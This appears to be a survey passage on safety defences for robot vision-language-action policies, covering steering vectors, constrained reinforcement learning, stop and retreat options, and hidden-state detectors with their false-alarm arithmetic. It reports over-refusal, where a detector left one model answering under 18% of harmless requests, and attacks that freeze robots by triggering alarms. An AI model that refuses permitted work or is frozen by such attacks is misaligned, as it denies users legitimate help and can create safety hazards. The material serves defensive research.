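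Some word meanings from the original image-text model survive robot training and still affect movement. This limited transfer does not show that the old refusal direction also survives, or that it would produce a useful movement if it did.

*DiMaS* (2026) reports that steering methods from language models transfer poorly to policies that produce movements with a separate network, called the action expert. It finds that adding a fixed direction to the hidden states is not enough, and proposes matching whole distributions of hidden states instead.

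In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden states at one layer with close approximations built from a small number of learned features. The effect depended heavily on the architecture. In OpenVLA, task success fell from 68.0% to 0.2% or less at three of the four layers they tried, although the approximations preserved at least 91% of the hidden states' variance. In π₀.₅, task success stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

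The failed OpenVLA runs typically ended with the arm barely moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept outputting the same tiny movements.

Jin and colleagues also edited individual features in π₀.₅. Edits to the language-model part had little effect, while most of the edits they chose for the action expert made it fail. A developer therefore has to look for a suitable place to steer in each model.

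Several projects contrast successful and failed runs instead of refused and answered requests. *RoboIRS* (2026) computes a separate vector for each layer, each step of the action expert's calculation and each position in the planned movement. For π₀.₅, this gives 18 × 10 × 10 = 1,800 vectors. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures how reinforcement learning shifted π₀.₅'s hidden states, and adds that shift to the original model's hidden states at different strengths α. The table gives success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks.

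| Tasks | No steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 82.8% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| Object | 95.4% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 85.0% | 86.4% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% |

The strength that works best for Object tasks lowers scores on Goal tasks by almost 10 points. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats steering as feedback control, which is a possible remedy. For speed, this would mean measuring how fast the arm moves and adjusting α until the arm reaches the desired speed.

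A vector that points towards success does not indicate whether the robot should do the task. In *HazardArena*, policies that got better at safe tasks also got better at dangerous ones, so steering towards success could also make a robot better at dangerous tasks.

### Training limits into the policy

SafeVLA, a method from 2025, changes the policy's weights. *VLSA* (2025) describes it as adding safety constraints to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The general form of such constrained learning is

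maximise the expected reward R, subject to expected cost C ≤ d

where C counts unsafe events such as collisions and d is the permitted average. Training usually maximises R − λ(C − d) instead, and raises the penalty λ while the cost is above the limit.

This approach needs no refusal direction, and the trained policy runs as fast as before. But it limits only the average damage across runs. If the limit d is 0.5, a robot that causes damage of 0.5 in every run meets it, and so does a robot that causes no damage in 99 runs and damage of 50 in the hundredth. The second robot may be far more dangerous to have at home. *VLSA* also objects that nothing enforces the limit once the robot is running, and proposes a separate layer to enforce it.

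*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can, but rewards recovery instead when it is close to the point where it no longer can. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports safety costs 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and a task success rate 13 percentage points higher.

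No one has directly compared these methods with the concept dictionary, and they address partly different dangers. Chen and colleagues point out that constrained learning mainly targets how a robot carries out a task, such as whether it hits something on the way. But a robot can hand a knife to a child without hitting anything. Teaching it not to do so requires a cost function that covers that outcome, or demonstrations of refusal, as in *HazardArena*.

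### What a robot can do instead of refusing

Refusing is more complicated for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot that refuses halfway through a task may still be holding an object, and the right response depends on what that object is.

| Response | How a defence could produce it | When it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Replace the next movements with holding still | The gripper is pressing on someone's finger |
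| Slow down | Steer towards "slow" | The robot is moving a pan away from a fire |
| Retreat | Train on demonstrations that return home | Someone is now standing in the return path |
| Hand over to a person | Raise an alarm and wait | The person needs ten seconds and the robot has one |

Even "stop" is ambiguous for a robot holding a heavy pot. If the motors keep their position, the robot keeps holding the pot. If a safety switch cuts the power and the arm has no brakes, the pot may fall, and from a height of one metre it would reach the floor in about 0.45 seconds.

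A robot arm that is already moving slowly can stop in a shorter distance. Chen and colleagues ran their policy twice a second on a real arm. If a gripper is moving at 0.5 metres per second and a hand appears just after the policy has run, the arm can travel 25 cm before the policy runs again. Braking at 2 metres per second squared adds 0.5²/(2 × 2) metres, or about 6 cm, for a total of about 31 cm. At 0.1 metres per second, the total is only about 5 cm. In this example, a steering vector that reliably slows the arm near people would do more good than one that stops it after the danger appears.

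An output filter can hold back a chatbot's answer, but it can't undo some of the harm a robot does, such as a cut. If a robot has already poured ammonia into bleach, stopping it leaves the toxic gas in the room. A defence therefore has to act before the commit stage, and preferably before the robot moves. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the real robot, only 12 of the models' 214 refusals came after the task had begun.

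Attackers can also exploit a robot that stops too readily. Li and colleagues list freezing attacks among the known threats to robot policies. If a defence stops the robot at every alarm, an attacker could also freeze it by setting off the alarm, so false alarms can be a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

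## Can a detector that reads hidden states watch a continuous stream?

A hidden-state detector is fast enough to watch a continuous stream, because it adds only a small calculation to what the model already computes. Robot-failure detectors work this way, running a few checks per second. Accuracy is harder to achieve, because a false-alarm rate that might be tolerable for single requests makes a detector useless at hundreds of checks a minute, and thresholds that work on familiar tasks often fail on new ones.

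### How false alarms add up

A detector that checks a harmless stream ten times a second makes 600 checks a minute. If it wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of checks, it will raise six false alarms a minute on average. If the checks were independent, the chance of a minute without a false alarm would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per minute, the rate p per check has to satisfy

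1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0085%, or one false alarm in about 11,700 checks. Representational contrastive scoring flagged at least 10% of harmless still-image inputs, a rate more than a thousand times higher.

Real checks are correlated, though. Two frames a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same, so the detector usually classifies them the same way. The table compares independent checks with checks that are correlated in two simple ways.

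| How the checks are related | Minutes without a false alarm, at 1% per check | Rate per check that gives 5% per minute |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.2% | 0.0085% |
| The ten checks in each second always agree | 55% | 0.085% |
| All 600 checks agree | 99% | 5% |

Every row averages six false alarms a minute, and correlation only bunches them together. In the last row, 99 minutes out of 100 have no false alarms, and in the remaining one the detector flags all 600 checks. A developer who doesn't know the correlation can set p to 0.05/600, or about 0.0083%, which keeps the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute at or below 5% whatever the correlation.

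Because false alarms bunch together, a few people may get most of them, for example if the detector mistakes one family's kitchen for a dangerous scene. Correlation between checks also makes frequent checking less useful. A detector that recognises a harmful frame half the time would catch 99.9% of events in ten independent checks, but only 50% if the ten checks always agree.

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about 0.06% of minutes. If the ten checks in each second always agree, waiting doesn't reduce false alarms, because each one lasts at least ten checks. Waiting also delays detection. If a robot policy runs every 0.4 seconds, the third alarm comes 0.8 seconds after the first, and a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 40 cm in that time.

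Another remedy is to have a slower model confirm each alarm. In Cao and colleagues' test on video generators, this cut wrongful stops from 4.4% to 0.4% of harmless streams, each only 81 frames long. If stretches of that length were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop over 20 of them would fall from about 59% to 8%.

### Judging an unfinished request

A detector that checks a stream also has to classify incomplete inputs. Someone who has said "How do I kill" may go on to name a frozen computer program or a person. Waiting for the rest of the question makes a false alarm less likely but leaves less time to act.

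The same problem affects training. Most datasets have one label for a complete request, but a harmful recording can begin with several harmless seconds. Labelling those seconds as harmful may teach the detector to flag ordinary openings, while labelling them as harmless may teach it to ignore early signs of danger.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, avoided this difficulty by judging only complete requests. Their detector, OmniGuard, covers text in 73 languages and ciphers as well as pictures and speech. (The similarly named *OmniGuard* (2025) describes separate guard models that reason about an input before giving a verdict.)

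OmniGuard first looks for a layer at which the model represents the same content similarly in different forms. For N English sentences e and their translations l, it computes

U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

The first average covers matching pairs and the second covers mismatched ones. The subtraction matters because some layers give all inputs similar hidden states. If matching pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.90, U is only 0.05. A layer with similarities of 0.80 and 0.30 scores 0.50, so it is the better choice. The researchers compared images with captions and speech recordings with transcripts. The best layer was layer 22 of 28 in an image-text model and layer 21 of 32 in a speech model.

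They then averaged that layer's hidden states over all the tokens in a request and trained a small classifier on the result. The text, picture and speech versions use three different models, each with its own classifier, so the procedure carried over between kinds of input but the trained detector did not.

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual text benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for the best separate guard model. It caught 95.4% of harmful requests on six image-text benchmarks, and its accuracy on spoken requests ranged from 82.0% to 98.9%. It checked a set of prompts in 0.04 seconds, about 120 times faster than the fastest separate guard.

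The picture results don't include a false-alarm rate, because all the test requests were harmful. The detector caught only 0.4% of requests written in base64, so it did not simply flag every picture. But its harmless training examples all came from one dataset, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset. In speech, accuracy was lowest on a set of online comments that also includes harmless ones.

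In a stream, averaging over the whole request would dilute a short harmful segment. Qwen3-Omni's sound encoder produces about 750 embeddings per minute of speech, so one harmful second makes up less than 2% of a one-minute average. A moving five-second window would raise this share to 20%, but the detector would then have to make a new decision for every window, and the false alarms would add up again.

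### A weaker result in another comparison

Wang and colleagues used OmniGuard as a baseline for OmniSteer and found much less benefit. On average across their three models, 76.7% of responses to harmful requests were safe with OmniGuard, compared with 69.9% without a defence and 91.2% with OmniSteer. The table shows how adding OmniGuard changed the results.

| Model | Harmless text requests answered | Harmless spoken requests answered | Safe answers to harmful video requests |
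|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85.7% → 85.3% | 86.0% → 76.9% | 57.9% → 77.2% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 73.1% → 17.9% | 78.8% → 35.0% | 84.1% → 89.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 81.2% → 80.9% | 73.9% → 71.6% | 34.6% → 35.7% |

The detector let Baichuan-Omni answer only 17.86% of harmless text requests. The training data may be the reason. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on HoliSafeBench, which pairs pictures with text, and on spoken versions of harmful requests. They name no text-only set and no harmless speech, so the classifier could have learned to treat any request without a picture as harmful. Consistent with this, Baichuan-Omni still answered 96.2% of harmless requests with pictures. The mistake isn't inevitable, since the detector avoided it on the other two models.

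The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OmniGuard, since the researchers who ran it were promoting a rival method and chose OmniGuard's training data. It still shows that following the same procedure on a new model can produce an unusable detector, as it did on Baichuan-Omni despite a 99.9% rate of safe answers to harmful text.

### Predicting that a robot will fail

The clearest tests of hidden-state detectors over time are on robot policies. These detectors predict whether the robot will fail at its task, so they share only the general idea with detectors used for refusal. They can miss dangers, because a robot can succeed at a harmful task.

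*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads a policy's last-layer hidden states each time the policy plans its next movements. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs of several tasks, labelling each run only by its outcome. In one version, the score at time t is a running total,

s(t) = Σ σ(g(e)), summed over all steps up to t

where e is the hidden state at one step, g is the network and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. A second version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

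A running total rises even when the robot is doing well, so a fixed threshold would produce more false alarms in long runs. The researchers therefore used functional conformal prediction, which uses the scores of successful runs to set a threshold that changes over time. A simpler version of the method would record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th-lowest of these as the threshold. A new successful run would then have at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding it.

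This addresses the accumulation of false alarms because the limit applies to the whole run. It needs no assumption about how the checks within a run are correlated, but it does assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Because the limit is per run, a robot that completes 100 tasks a day would still raise about five false alarms a day.

On simulated tasks not seen in training, the running-total version reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best older method. Comparing several sampled movements gave slightly better results on two of the four benchmarks, but sampling ten at a time cut one policy's speed by more than half, while the detector takes under a millisecond. On a real robot arm, with 60 runs of each of 13 tasks, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on the unseen tasks.

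The false-alarm limit also did not hold reliably on unseen tasks. On three of five benchmarks, the detector flagged more successful runs than the chosen limit allowed. The researchers attribute this to differences between the calibration tasks and the new ones.

Failed runs can also be hard to collect, so some newer detectors don't use them. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates from the hidden states how much of the task is complete, then raises an alarm when progress differs from what would be expected based on successful demonstrations. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines checks for unusual hidden states and for contradictions between successive planned movements. To handle changed surroundings or instructions, *SAFECAST* (2026) proposes different data for training and calibrating the *SAFE* detector.

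### Does the warning come in time?

A detector can have a high AUROC even if its alarm comes after the robot has dropped a cup. *SAFE* marks when failures occurred and uses plots to compare these times with its detector's average alarm times. It concludes that the detector may be able to warn before a failure, but does not report how often it did.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure itself. A Gemini model marked the failure times from video. The researchers scored each detector by the average share of failures it caught across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, where the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs wrongly flagged. A detector that flagged successful and failing runs equally often, and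 always in time, would score 20%.

The same paper also proposes a detector, VLA-TuG. When training on a failed run, it uses only the steps before the failure, because later steps mainly teach a detector to recognise a run that has already failed. The table shows scores on unseen tasks.

| Test | *SAFE*, recurrent version | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π₀.₅ policy | 34.9% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO, GR00T policy | 51.2% | 47.4% |
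| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.4% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 25.1% | 25.8% |

VLA-TuG's largest gain, 13 points, was on LIBERO with the π₀.₅ policy. On LIBERO-X, its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks. But on unfamiliar real-robot tasks, both detectors were only slightly better than the 20% reference. VLA-TuG reached 47.6% on familiar real-robot tasks, so the weak result comes largely from the change of task.

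Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated the threshold differently. The user sets a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures caught in time, and the method searches for thresholds that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If it finds none, it reports that the detector cannot meet the targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the targets chosen.

When the method did return a threshold, it met both targets every time on familiar tasks, and met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of cases on unseen tasks. A simpler conformal method always returned a threshold, but it met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of experiments. The false-alarm targets were loose, allowing false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful runs.

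With both rates, one can calculate how often an alarm is right. If a share π of runs fail, the detector catches at least a share β of them and it flags at most a share α of successful runs, then

share of alarms that are correct ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

If a detector flags at least β = 60% of failed runs and at most α = 15% of successful ones, at least half of its alarms are correct when 20% of runs fail. For a more reliable robot that fails in 2% of runs, the guaranteed share of correct alarms drops to about 8%. A detector can therefore become less useful as the policy improves, even if its error rates stay the same.

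Podolinsky and colleagues also used the alarm to trigger corrections. In one demonstration, the system paused the policy before it put a bowl in the wrong compartment, moved the gripper towards the right one, and let the policy continue. The paper gives only individual examples of these corrections and lists the lack of an evaluation as a limitation.

### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

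A detector that reads only the current state cannot flag a problem until signs of it appear. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes predicting the consequences of several possible movements and choosing among them before the robot acts.

1. An encoder turns recent camera images into an embedding, and the robot policy and other planners suggest up to 16 sequences of movements.
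2. For each sequence, a second network predicts the embeddings 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead. It predicts vectors instead of pictures, which takes much less computation.
3. Small networks estimate from these predictions how likely the robot is to make progress, collide, get stuck or fail, and the system ranks the sequences accordingly.
4. A safety shield rejects every sequence that breaks a fixed rule about collisions, joint limits, speed or stopping distance. The robot starts the highest-ranked sequence that is left.

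If the shield rejects everything, the robot stops, tries backing up or replanning, and finally asks a person for help. The shield contains no trained network, and a good ranking cannot override it, so the only hard limits come from ordinary calculations about the robot's shape and surroundings, not from the embeddings.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on long LIBERO tasks in simulation, with 600 runs for each version.

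| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With ranking by predicted embeddings | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Predictions in embedding space halved the collision rate when used alone, but adding them to the shield lowered it only from 4% to 3%. In the combined system, they mainly helped the robot finish more tasks. The gain in task completion over the shield alone is statistically significant, but the 3-point gain over the ranking alone is not.

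The paper's main measure of missed collisions is hard to interpret. It fell from 21% with an existing encoder's features to 14% with the full method. The paper reports setting each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, but random guessing with a threshold set this way should miss about 10%, and the paper lists it as missing 88%. The calibration results are clearer. A training term that rewards accurate probabilities cut the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates from 14 to 4 percentage points, with almost no change in how well the model ranked risky movements.

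On a robot's own computer, a full decision took a median of 590 milliseconds, too slow to control the arm directly. The shield took 14 milliseconds, so in the proposed design it runs in the fast control loop and uses the latest available ranking. If the ranking comes too late, the robot continues with the policy and the shield.

Zhong and colleagues did not run tests on a real robot. The paper's title refers to different kinds of robots, and each kind has its own shield in the design, but they did not test whether one prediction network works across them. The shield also relies on sensor data and a model of the robot, so it cannot account for a transparent object that the depth camera misses or a person who steps into the arm's path after the check.
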